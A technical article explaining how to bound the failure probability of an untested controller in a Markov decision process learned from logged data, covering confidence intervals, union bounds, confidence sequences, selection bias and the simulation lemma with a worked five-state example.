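# From errors in learned transition probabilities to bounds on reachability for a new controller

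## Predicting the failure probability of a controller that has never run

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system whose next state depends partly on chance and partly on a controller's action. Engineers use MDPs to plan robot movements, and medical researchers use them to compare treatment plans. If the probabilities in the model are right, a short calculation gives the chance that a particular controller will bring the system into a state it should avoid, such as a collision. But someone has to estimate those probabilities first, often from records of the system running under a different controller. Errors in the estimates can cause much larger errors in the calculated chance of failure, so anyone who has to approve the new controller needs an upper bound on the error in that calculated chance.

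### States, actions and controllers

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and each action a available in s, a probability distribution P(·|s,a) over next states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the next cell with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. These probabilities represent what the designer cannot control, such as people in the way or faulty hardware. The choice between east and southeast has no probability until someone supplies a rule for choosing.

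Such a rule is called a policy. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) mainly uses the term "adversary" and mentions "strategy" and "scheduler", while *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) also accepts "controller". The logging policy, β, was in force when the data were recorded. The new controller, π, is a policy that an engineer has computed from those data but has not yet run on the real system.

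A policy's choice of action may in general be random and depend on the whole history of a run. For a simpler policy, the choice depends only on the current state, and π(a|s) denotes the probability that π takes action a in state s. Forejt and colleagues point out that there is always a policy of this simpler kind, with no randomisation, that attains the lowest possible probability of ever reaching a given set of states. With a deadline, the best action can also depend on the number of steps remaining, but the designer can include the clock in the state.

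Once π is in place, no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions that π might take:

P^π(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a)

### Reachability, safety and the recursion

The reachability probability of a set of states is the chance that a run enters the set, either within H steps or ever. If the set contains the unsafe states, reliability engineers call this the failure probability and actuaries call it the ruin probability, as *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (2023) notes. The probability of staying safe is one minus the failure probability.

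Write U for the unsafe set and v_k(s) for the probability that the chain, starting from s, enters U within k steps. With no steps left, the answer is 1 inside U and 0 outside it. For k ≥ 1,

v_k(s) = 1 if s is in U, and otherwise v_k(s) = Σ_s' P^π(s'|s) · v_{k−1}(s')

The second case splits a run at its first step. The chain moves to s' with probability P^π(s'|s), and k−1 steps remain. By the Markov property, the rest of the run depends only on s' and not on how the chain got there, so v_{k−1}(s') is the correct probability of failure in the remaining steps. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive the corresponding recursion for the probability of staying inside a safe set, in continuous state spaces where integrals replace the sums. They also prove that the two versions are equivalent, because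 a run is safe exactly when it never enters the complement of the safe set.

A reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching a goal without passing through an unsafe state first. The same recursion computes it if goal states have value 1 and unsafe states have value 0. With a limit of H steps, H rounds of the recursion give the exact answer. Without a limit, the values v_k rise towards the probability of ever reaching U.

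### A five-state example

An example system has a start state, two intermediate states x and y, a goal state and an unsafe state. From the start state, action a always leads to x and action b always leads to y. The controller makes no further choices in x or y, and each run ends in the goal state or the unsafe state.

| State | Stays | Reaches goal | Becomes unsafe | Eventual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
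| x (after a) | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 5% |
| y (after b) | 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 2% |

The last column follows from the others. A run leaves y with probability 0.1 at each step, and 0.002 of that 0.1 goes to the unsafe state, so 0.002/0.1, or 2%, of the runs that pass through y end in the unsafe state. The same division for x gives 0.005/0.1, or 5%.

Let π be the controller that always takes b. The recursion gives v₁(y) = 0.002, v₂(y) = 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0038, v₃(y) = 0.00542, and in general v_k(y) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.9^k). Getting from the start to y takes one step, so π fails within ten steps with probability v₉(y), which is 1.2%. It reaches the goal with probability 60.0%, and in the remaining 38.7% of runs the system is still in y. Its ten-step safety is therefore 98.8%, but its ten-step reach-avoid probability is only 60.0%, so it matters which of the two is required. By fifty steps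 the failure probability is 1.99%, and almost every run has either failed or reached the goal.

### The bound that the engineer needs

Now suppose the engineer has only logs, not the table. In 10,000 recorded episodes, β took a 9,900 times and b 100 times. An episode has ten transitions from x or y on average, so the logs contain about 99,000 transitions from x and 1,000 from y. If we ignore sampling error and assume that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, 900 of the 1,000 transitions from y lead back to y, 98 to the goal and 2 to the unsafe state.

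The engineer takes these frequencies as the transition probabilities of a learned model, P̂, and looks for the safest controller in it. That controller is π, which chooses b, because b leads to failure in 2% of runs and a in 5%. The 2% is the plug-in estimate for π, which is the reachability probability computed as if the learned model were exact.

The plug-in estimate is correct here by assumption, but the engineer cannot know this, and two failures are weak evidence. If the true failure probability from y were 4%, about a quarter of such logs would still contain two failures or fewer.

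What the engineer needs is a number p⁺, computed from the logs, for which

Pr(p^π ≤ p⁺) ≥ 1 − δ

where p^π is the true probability that π reaches the unsafe set and δ is a small tolerance, say 0.05. Two different chances appear in this line, and they are easy to run together. The number p⁺ limits how often π fails when it runs. The tolerance δ is about the logs. A fresh set of 10,000 episodes under β would have led to a somewhat different p⁺, and at most 5% of such sets may lead to one that lies below the truth. Shrinking δ makes the engineer's claim more reliable and does nothing for the safety of π.

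The engineer picked π because it did well on these logs, and it may have done well partly because of errors in the data. A bound that holds for one controller chosen in advance is therefore not guaranteed to hold for π, but a bound that holds for all controllers at once still applies.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses confidence intervals on the individual transition probabilities to derive a lower bound on a policy's true performance that holds with probability 1−δ. For a failure probability, the same approach gives an upper bound, which is the kind of result the engineer needs. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) work on nearly the same problem: a fixed dataset from an earlier policy, a new policy that nobody runs before deployment, and a reach-avoid requirement. However, their basic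 lemma bounds the best reach-avoid probability that any controller could attain from each state, which they use to rule out dangerous actions, while the engineer needs a bound for one particular controller.

Other work uses similar vocabulary but has a weaker or broader aim. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines safe policy improvement as finding a new policy that, with high probability, does no worse than the old one, up to an agreed loss. In the example, β fails in 4.97% of episodes, and nearly all of these failures pass through x, so a guarantee of this type would compare π's failure rate with 4.97%. The comparison doesn't establish whether a 4.97% failure rate is acceptable, and Galesloot and colleagues make the same criticism of a standard method in the field.

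Predicting the probability that a new controller fails within H steps is a special case of off-policy evaluation, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes as estimating the expected total reward of one policy, to within a chosen error, from data that another policy generated. If a run receives a reward of 1 the first time it enters the unsafe set and nothing otherwise, the expected total reward equals the failure probability, so results on off-policy evaluation apply here. For a safety decision, though, only underestimating the failure probability does harm.

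### Why nobody can simply count the failures of π

The natural way to estimate a controller's failure probability is to run it many times and count the failures. But π has never run, and running it may be unacceptable. Yin and colleagues observe that experiments on the real system are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a treatment policy learned from hospital records. In his view, nobody should deploy such a policy before certifying, with stated confidence, that it improves on current practice. Even where testing is permissible, it can take a very long time. To claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure.

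The logs in the example contain 497 failures, but these are failures of β. Dividing 497 by 10,000 gives the 4.97% just mentioned, which is more than twice the true failure probability of π.

One could keep only the episodes in which β happened to act as π would have. This works in the example because each run involves a single decision. There are 100 such episodes, two of which failed, so the estimate is 2%. But if a run involves 20 decisions and β agrees with π half the time at each, only one run in 2²⁰, about one in a million, matches π throughout. About 99% of logs of 10,000 episodes would then contain no matching run.

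Importance sampling generalizes this idea. It multiplies the outcome of each logged episode by a weight, the product of π(a|s)/β(a|s) over all the decisions in the episode, so that the average estimates the failure probability under π. In the five-state example, episodes with b have weight 100 and episodes with a have weight 0, and the estimate is again 2 × 100/10,000 = 2%. With 20 decisions as above, a matching episode has a weight of about a million. Nearly every set of logs yields an estimate of zero, and the rare set with one matching failure yields an estimated probability of around 105. The method is correct on average but close to useless on any single set of logs.

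*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem. The variances of the individual steps multiply, so the variance of the whole weight can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The paper instead reweights states by how often each policy visits them, which removes the long product. A milder fix is to weight the outcome at each step only by the decisions up to that step. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that neither method is guaranteed to reduce the variance for runs of limited length, and gave conditions under which each does. For long runs, they also gave conditions under which the variance grows exponentially with the original weights but only polynomially with either alternative. The exponential growth can therefore sometimes be avoided, but this requires using some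 of the structure of the process.

A learned model uses that structure by splitting the episodes into individual transitions. In the case with 20 decisions, the 10,000 episodes contain 200,000 transitions, and in about half of them β took the action that π would have taken. Each of these is usable evidence about P, whatever β did before or afterwards. The recursion then joins transitions from different episodes when one ends in the state where the other begins, and so constructs runs of π that do not appear in the data.

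### Two assumptions

Joining two transitions this way is valid only if the first really ends in the same state in which the second begins. We therefore assume, first, that the recorded state is the full state and that nothing outside the record affects both the action and what happens next.

A variant of the example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that one episode in ten has a fault which the logs do not record, and that 20% of the runs through y fail when the fault is present. Suppose also that β was a human operator who noticed the fault and never took b when it was present. Then every logged transition from y comes from an episode without the fault, and the failure probability estimated from the logs is 2%. The new controller takes b whether or not the fault is present, so its true failure probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Logging more episodes under the same operator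 would not correct the estimate. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) addresses such cases by distinguishing the transition statistics in the logs from those in operation and using causal inference to get from the first to the second.

An engineer can test part of this assumption by comparing the transitions from y after long and short stays in y. If they look different, the record is missing something that affects them. This test would not detect the operator's fault, because the logs contain no run through y with the fault present.

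The second assumption is that P is the same in the logs and in deployment. Wear, a change of season, or the new controller itself can break this assumption. Yin and colleagues mention video streaming, where the choice of bitrate affects the later load on the network. If a provider collects logs from a few thousand streams under β and then moves all its customers to π at once, π will run under a different network load from the one in the logs.

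## From logged transitions to confidence intervals

The learned model's probability of 0.002 for the transition from y to the unsafe state is estimated from only two observed failures, so the true probability could be higher or lower. A confidence interval computed from the log contains the true probability for all but a small, chosen fraction of the logs that β might have produced. To bound the failure probability of π, the engineer needs such intervals for many transitions, and they must all hold at once.

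### Sharing out the permitted error

Suppose m transitions have unknown probabilities and the engineer accepts a chance δ that at least one interval is wrong. The usual approach is to build each interval so that its chance of missing the true probability is at most δ/m. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that at least one interval misses is at most m × δ/m = δ. The bound doesn't require the misses to be independent, which matters because the frequencies of the transitions out of one state always add up to 1.

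*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) splits the permitted error over transitions in this way. Statistical model checking estimates a system's properties from simulated runs. The paper presents its algorithm as the first practical one to give guarantees for MDPs without a time limit. An earlier method would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe on some 12-state chains.

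The example has six unknown probabilities, three at x and three at y. The two actions in the start state need no intervals, provided the engineer knows that each has only one possible successor. With δ = 0.05, each interval may miss the true value with probability δ_T = 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The width of an interval depends on δ_T only through a logarithm, so it grows slowly with the number of transitions. A model with a million times as many transitions would have Hoeffding intervals (the first kind below) less than twice as wide for the same counts.

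The division by the number of transitions has to apply to the permitted error, not to the interval's half-width. A formula in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) divides the half-width instead, which is probably a slip of notation. Taken literally, it would give a half-width of about 0.007 for the probability of staying in y, and that interval would miss the true value in about 45% of logs.

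### Four constructions

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives the simplest interval. If n is the count n(s,a), then with probability at least 1 − δ_T

|P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2n) )

In the example, ln(2/δ_T) = ln 240 = 5.48. The half-width is therefore √(5.48/2,000) = 0.052 at y and 0.0053 at x, which has 99,000 transitions. Galesloot and colleagues build their interval model with this formula because it is simple, and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

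For the transition from y to the unsafe state, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 0.054, and the upper limit is 27 times the observed frequency. The interval's width does not depend on the observed frequency, so it has to be wide enough for a true probability of one half, where observed frequencies vary most. When the true probability is 0.002, the standard error is about 11 times smaller. Failures are usually rare in a system that anyone would consider deploying, so Hoeffding's inequality is loosest for the transitions that matter most for safety.

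An alternative is to bound the errors of a whole row P(·|s,a) together. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, restate a result by Weissman and others for a row with k possible successors. With probability at least 1 − δ_row,

Σ_s' |P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)| ≤ √( 2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ_row) / n )

The left-hand side is the L1 distance between the two rows. Half of it is the total variation distance, or transition error, e(s,a), which is also the largest error in the probability of any set of successors. The term 2^k − 2 in the formula comes from a union bound over these sets, excluding the empty set and the full set.

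With two rows in the example, δ_row is 0.025, and the bound on e at y is 0.052. This equals the Hoeffding half-width because any group drawn from the three successors is either a single successor or all but one, so both methods control the same errors. The bounds differ when there are more successors. For ten successors, 1,000 transitions and the same δ_row, the L1 formula limits the transition error to 0.073. Separate Hoeffding intervals have a half-width of 0.058, but they allow a transition error of up to 0.29, because five of the probabilities could be too high by 0.058 while the other five are too low. The L1 radius is therefore better for bounding e(s,a), although separate intervals are better for a single rare transition.

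Empirical Bernstein intervals use the variance observed in the data. In the form that Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give, the half-width is

√( 2σ̂² ln(3/δ_T) / n ) + 7 ln(3/δ_T) / (3(n − 1))

where σ̂² is the sample variance, here very close to P̂(1 − P̂). For the unsafe transition from y the first term is 0.005 and the second 0.014, so the upper limit is 0.021. The second term is the price of estimating the variance. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and at x it hardly matters.

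The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, needs no such approximation. If the transition occurred c times in n trials, the upper limit is the probability u at which c or fewer occurrences would have a chance of only δ_T/2:

Σ_{i=0}^{c} C(n,i) u^i (1 − u)^{n−i} = δ_T/2

The lower limit comes from the same calculation with c or more occurrences in place of c or fewer. For 2 failures in 1,000 transitions, the left-hand side of the equation for the upper limit u has three terms, and u is 0.0095. With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer would need about 49,000 transitions from y, instead of 1,000, to get an upper limit this low at the same observed frequency.

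| Method | Unsafe from y (2 in 1,000) | Unsafe from x (495 in 99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.054 | 0 to 0.0103 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 0.021 | 0.0041 to 0.0059 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0001 to 0.0095 | 0.0044 to 0.0056 |

The textbook interval based on the normal distribution isn't valid here, although its upper limit at y is lower still, at 0.0057. If the true probability were 0.006, about 6% of logs would show two failures or fewer and so give an upper limit that is too low, but the permitted share is only 0.4%. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject this interval and several others because they either fall below the stated confidence for small samples or reach it only on average over the possible true values. They recommend Clopper-Pearson for frequencies near 0 or 1, and prefer the Wilson interval with a continuity correction for frequencies near one half, where it is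 slightly narrower.

### How much data better intervals save

Meggendorfer and colleagues first measured the savings on standard benchmark models by comparing how many samples each method needs to estimate every transition probability to a given precision. Replacing Hoeffding intervals with Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced the number by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44, with an average of 1.28. The comparison assumes the worst case, a frequency of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is least loose, so we can infer little from it about rare failures such as the one at y.

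They also compared bounds on actual reachability probabilities. They computed the precision that the baseline achieved on a fixed set of samples, then looked for the smallest part of that set with which their improved method was at least as precise. The improved method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and more than ten times fewer in six of the nine cases. In the best case, it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140.

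Much of this larger saving probably comes from the structure of the model rather than the intervals. The improved method allocates none of the permitted error to transitions that cannot affect the answer, and it can treat a cluster of states as a single step. In the example, an engineer who cares only about eventual failure could ignore how long runs stay in y and count only the 100 departures, two of which went to the unsafe state. That would leave one unknown probability at y instead of three, because a row with two successors needs only one interval.

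### Counts that depend on the outcomes

The formulas so far assume that n was fixed before anyone collected the data. In logs of whole runs, n isn't fixed in advance, because the outcome of one transition affects whether there is another to record. For example, each time a run stays in y, it adds one more transition from y.

Hoeffding's inequality still doesn't apply if we treat n as fixed once the logs are complete. If 100 completed runs passed through y, the logs contain exactly 100 departures, so the observed frequency of leaving is 100/n, which is not random once n is fixed. The dependence of n on the observed transitions can also bias the estimate. With a single run through y, the frequency of leaving is one divided by the length of the stay. Its average over many such logs is 26%, although the true probability is 10%. With 100 runs the average falls to 10.1%, but a guarantee must still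 account for the remaining bias.

We can imagine that each state-action pair has an endless list of successors, drawn independently from P(·|s,a) before the first run, and that each visit reveals the next entry. The Markov property makes this equivalent to the real process, and Suilen and colleagues appeal to that property when they treat the visits in a trajectory as independent experiments. The entries are independent, but the number revealed depends on their values, and a fixed-sample interval doesn't allow for this.

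The engineer could decide in advance to use only the first 800 transitions from y, and to use the trivial interval from 0 to 1 if the logs contain fewer. The sample size is then fixed, and Hoeffding's half-width rises only from 0.052 to 0.059. But the engineer has to guess the count reasonably well before seeing the logs.

Another repair is a union bound over all possible counts. A count of j can receive a permitted error of 6δ_T/(π²j²), and these shares add up to δ_T over all j, so the interval is valid whatever the count turns out to be. At n = 1,000 the share is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so Hoeffding's half-width at y almost doubles, to 0.099, and the exact upper limit for the unsafe transition rises from 0.0095 to 0.025.

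This is wasteful, because the frequency after 1,000 transitions is nearly the same as after 999, and the union bound pays for both in full. A confidence sequence exploits the overlap: it is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ_T, contain the true value at every count simultaneously. One of the sequences that Kueffner and colleagues study rejects a candidate probability q once

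∫₀¹ u^c (1 − u)^{n−c} du / ( q^c (1 − q)^{n−c} ) > 1/δ_T

The numerator is the likelihood of the observed transitions averaged over all possible probabilities u, and the denominator is their likelihood under q. If q is the true probability, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1 as data arrive. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the ratio ever exceeding 1/δ_T is at most δ_T. For 2 failures in 1,000, the upper limit is 0.0165, which is higher than the fixed-sample limit of 0.0095 but well below 0.025.

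Published algorithms often overlook these issues. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) state Hoeffding's inequality with the number of visits in simulated runs in place of a fixed sample size. They do account for repeated analysis of growing data, by allowing an error probability of 1/2^k in stage k. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. This suits their aim of eventually finding an optimal policy, but it doesn't give a 95% guarantee over all the stages.

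The more serious error is to collect data until the interval looks good enough and then report it as if the sample size had been fixed. Kueffner and colleagues found this error in six earlier works, including one by Suilen and colleagues. They prove that for some transition probabilities, and for any sufficiently small permitted error, a standard fixed-sample interval is certain to exclude the true probability at some sample size if sampling continues forever. A stopping rule can therefore end sampling exactly when the interval is wrong. They could not find a case where the implementations based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because that inequality is so conservative. The method of Ashok and colleagues avoids the error in principle by giving each new analysis a smaller share of the permitted error, but Kueffner and colleagues found that its original code did not divide it properly.

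In their experiments, a corrected version of that method needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. Those experiments let the algorithm choose where to sample next, so the factor doesn't carry over to fixed logs. For an engineer with a single set of logs, only the random count is a problem, and at y the Hoeffding half-width of 0.052 is wide enough to allow for it, since it is more than five standard errors of the frequency of staying. The exact limit of 0.0095 has much less slack, so the choice of repair matters more there.

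### Choosing the controller from the same data

Choosing the action that looks safest in the logs can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose that ten actions each fail 20% of the time and that the logs contain five trials of each. A given action shows no failures with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 98%. In that case, an optimizer that minimizes the observed failure rate will pick an action with no recorded failures, and the plug-in estimate of its failure probability will be 0%.

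Computing a separate confidence limit for each action doesn't correct for the optimizer's choice among them. Suppose there are 14 trials of each action instead of five. The one-sided 95% exact limit for an action with no failures in 14 trials is 19.3%, just below the true 20%. An action named in advance has no failures in 4.4% of logs, which is within the permitted 5%. But in 36% of logs at least one of the ten actions has no failures, and the optimizer picks such an action, so the nominal 95% limit for the chosen action is too low. If the engineer instead allows each limit a 0.5% chance of error, the limit for no failures in 14 trials rises to 31.5%, and all ten limits hold at once with at least 95% probability.

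The same distinction applies to controllers. Let p⁺(π) be an upper bound on the failure probability of π. A method designed for one controller fixed in advance guarantees that

for each π, Pr( p^π ≤ p⁺(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ

while the engineer needs

Pr( p^π ≤ p⁺(π) for every π ) ≥ 1 − δ

In the first statement, a different 5% of logs can be misleading for each controller, and an optimizer tends to find a controller for which the available logs are misleading. In the second, a single 5% of logs includes all those that are misleading for any controller.

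Intervals on the transitions give the second guarantee. Let p⁺(π) be the highest failure probability that π could have under any transition probabilities within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the true failure probability of every controller π is at most p⁺(π). The union bound has already limited the chance that any interval misses to δ, so these bounds hold for all controllers at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee therefore holds however the engineer chose π, even if they searched through every controller, discarded some after seeing their bounds and started again.

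The calculation doesn't depend on the number of controllers either. A system with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million deterministic controllers, but if each action has three possible successors, there are only 120 transitions to cover.

Galesloot and colleagues use this argument when they compute restrictions on a new policy from the same dataset as their intervals. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, use it for systems with continuous states, such as a drone that flies in wind and has a mass known only to within a range. They build an interval MDP that captures the drone's behaviour with a chosen confidence, optimize a controller on it, and carry the guarantee over to the drone.

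This protection applies only to the bound, so the plug-in estimate for the chosen controller still tends to be too low. The selection effect also returns if the engineer computes bounds with several of the constructions above and reports the lowest, because each bound holds in 95% of logs, but not necessarily the same 95%. The engineer can avoid this by choosing one construction in advance or dividing the permitted error among them.

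Splitting the logs is another way to deal with selection. The engineer chooses π from one half and computes its bound from the other, so the choice of π doesn't depend on the data used for the bound. Only the three transitions from y then need intervals, so each gets a larger share of the permitted error. But if each half contains one of the two failures, the exact upper limit for 1 failure in 500 is 0.0136, compared with 0.0095 from the full logs. In this example, covering every transition at once raises the upper limit less than using only half the data does.

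## How transition error accumulates over a fixed number of steps

Confidence intervals bound the error in each row of the learned model, but a run of π passes through many rows, and their small errors can add up to a large error in the failure probability. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds that error. For reachability within H steps, the lemma follows from applying the recursion for v_k to both the true system and the learned model.

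### An exact formula for the error

Write v̂_k(s) for the probability that π reaches U from s within k steps in the learned model. The plug-in estimate is then v̂_H at the start state. The two agree inside U and when no steps are left. For a state s outside U, subtracting one recursion from the other gives

v̂_k(s) − v_k(s) = Σ_s' P̂^π(s'|s) · v̂_{k−1}(s') − Σ_s' P^π(s'|s) · v_{k−1}(s')

The two sums differ in both the transition probabilities and the values. To separate the two effects, we add and subtract Σ_s' P̂^π(s'|s) · v_{k−1}(s'):

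v̂_k(s) − v_k(s) = Σ_s' [P̂^π(s'|s) − P^π(s'|s)] · v_{k−1}(s') + Σ_s' P̂^π(s'|s) · [v̂_{k−1}(s') − v_{k−1}(s')]

The first sum is the effect of getting one step wrong and everything after it right. The second is the error that we started with, but with one step fewer to go, averaged over the states to which the learned model moves next. We can expand it in the same way, and then expand what remains, until no steps are left and the difference is zero. The result is

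v̂_H(s₀) − v_H(s₀) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_{s,a} q̂_t(s,a) · Σ_s' [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] · v_{H−t−1}(s')

where q̂_t(s,a) is the probability, in the learned model, that a run of π is still going at step t and takes action a in state s. Nothing in the derivation is approximate. Jamieson's lecture slides on reinforcement learning likewise state the simulation lemma as an equality, although most authors state it as an inequality. The derivation also works if π changes its choices with the clock, and for the probability of reaching a goal.

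If we had instead added and subtracted Σ_s' P^π(s'|s) · v̂_{k−1}(s'), the formula would contain visits in the true system and values from the learned model. Both versions are exact, but the first is usually more convenient because the engineer can compute the visits from the learned model, and the true values, though unknown, lie between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the true probability of moving from y to the unsafe state is 0.004, not the 0.002 in the learned model, and the probability of moving to the goal is 0.096, not 0.098. A ten-step run under π enters y with nine steps left, so the expected number of visits to y is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁸, or 6.13. At each visit, the learned model puts 0.002 too much probability on the goal, where the value is 0, and 0.002 too little on the unsafe state, where the value is 1. The error is therefore −0.002 per visit and −0.0123 in total. The recursion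 gives a consistent result, with a failure probability of 1.2% in the learned model and 2.5% under the true probabilities.

### A bound that the engineer can compute

The differences P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a) in a row add up to zero. The learned model gives some successors too much probability, by e(s,a) in total, and others too little, by the same total. Since every value lies between 0 and 1, the innermost sum in the formula cannot exceed e(s,a) in size. It follows that

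|v̂_H(s₀) − v_H(s₀)| ≤ Σ_{s,a} N̂_H(s,a) · e(s,a)

where N̂_H(s,a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in s during the first H steps in the learned model. A run makes at most H transitions in H steps, so the right-hand side is at most H times the largest transition error.

The engineer doesn't know e(s,a) but can get an upper limit for it from the logs. In the example, the limit at y is 0.052, and the start state adds nothing, so the error over ten steps is at most 6.13 × 0.052, or 0.32. Adding the plug-in estimate of 1.2% guarantees that π fails within ten steps in at most about 33% of runs. With the cruder bound of ten times the largest error, that figure would be 53%.

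A guarantee of 33% is of little use for a controller that actually fails in 1.2% of runs. Much of the gap comes from treating the whole row error as if it could move probability from the goal to the unsafe state. The logs limit that error much more tightly, since the confidence sequence gives an upper limit of 0.0165 on the probability of moving from y to the unsafe state. The other version of the formula weights each underestimate by the learned value of the state reached. The unsafe transition is underestimated by at most 0.0145, which counts in full because the unsafe state has value 1. The probability of staying in y is underestimated by at most 0.052, but the learned value of y is always below 0.012. Together these errors add at most 0.0151 per visit. The true number of visits is unknown but cannot exceed nine, so the total error is at most 0.136 and the guarantee improves from 33% to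 about 15%.

The sum of N̂_H(s,a) · e(s,a) has the form of an expected total reward, with e(s,a) as the reward for taking action a in s. The engineer can therefore compute it in the learned model with the same kind of recursion as the failure probability. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses a related idea to find the policies for which a simulator is least reliable. It defines an "Error-MDP", in which the reward is a measure of the simulator's one-step error, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. In the five-state example, this search would pick the controller that always takes b, which is the one the engineer chose and the one with the least data in the logs. Its error bound over ten steps is 0.32, compared with 0.03 for the controller that always takes a.

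### Why the factor is H and not H squared

Most statements of the simulation lemma concern accumulated rewards, whose error grows with the square of the horizon. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, a wrong transition at step t can change all later rewards, which total up to H − t − 1. Summing over t gives a bound of e · H(H−1)/2, where e is the largest transition error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write the same bound as ε_T · H(H−1)/4, because their ε_T is the full L1 distance, which is twice e.

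With reachability, a wrong transition can at most turn a run that would have been safe into a failure, or the reverse. This changes the run's outcome by 1, regardless of how many steps remain. Such an error can occur at each of the H steps, so the bound is H · e.

The difference matters if an engineer takes a general result and codes failure as a reward of 1. With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the general formula gives an error of about 5, which is useless for bounding a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The reachability version gives 0.1. Part of the gap comes from scale, since the total reward over 100 steps can reach 100, and the general error also grows linearly with H when measured as a share of that maximum.

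The same thing happens with discounting, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which takes the place of the horizon. The standard bound for accumulated rewards is γe/(1−γ)², but for discounted reachability it is only γe/(1−γ). In *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Xu and colleagues say that some researchers simulate only short runs in a learned model, for example fewer than ten steps, because of the quadratic growth of the reward bound. They also object that the largest error over all state-action pairs is hard to assess in practice. That objection also applies to H · e, but much less to the sum weighted by visits, because that sum leaves out pairs that π never uses in the learned model.

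The linear bound can also be proved by working forwards in time. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that predict how well a computer program will perform by simulating each stage of its execution. It shows that the error in the predicted distribution over states grows by at most e per stage. If only the final state, after H stages, receives a score, and that score is between 0 and 1, the predicted score is wrong by at most H · e. The same bound applies to reachability if we treat runs that enter U as staying there, because the failure probability is then the probability of being in U at step H.

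Lee and colleagues conclude that it is better to predict the final score directly, which removes the factor H. They train their predictor on the results of programs that have already run. The engineer has no such results for π, and the outcomes of β can't replace them. Luo and colleagues describe a compromise, a model that takes several actions at once and predicts the states that follow. Errors don't compound within a block of actions, but a block is harder to predict than a single transition, and the logs would have to contain the sequences of actions that π chooses. If β rarely chose them, the engineer again has the problem of finding logged runs that match π.

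### The original lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first version of the lemma. Their algorithm explores an unknown system and has to decide when it has tried the actions in a state often enough to rely on its estimates. For a system with N states, they showed that a model predicts the return over T steps to within ε if every transition probability is accurate to within some α of the order of

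(ε / (N · T · G))²

where G is the largest possible return, which would be 1 for a reachability probability.

Kearns and Singh bound the error over whole runs. They call a transition small if its probability is at most β (a number here, not the logging policy). A run of T steps takes a small transition with probability at most βNT, and they set those runs aside. On all other runs, every transition has a probability above β, so an error of α is a relative error of at most α/β. The model's probability for the whole run is then between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T times the true probability. A lower β means fewer runs to set aside but larger relative errors on the rest. Kearns and Singh choose β = √α, which is why their condition contains a square.

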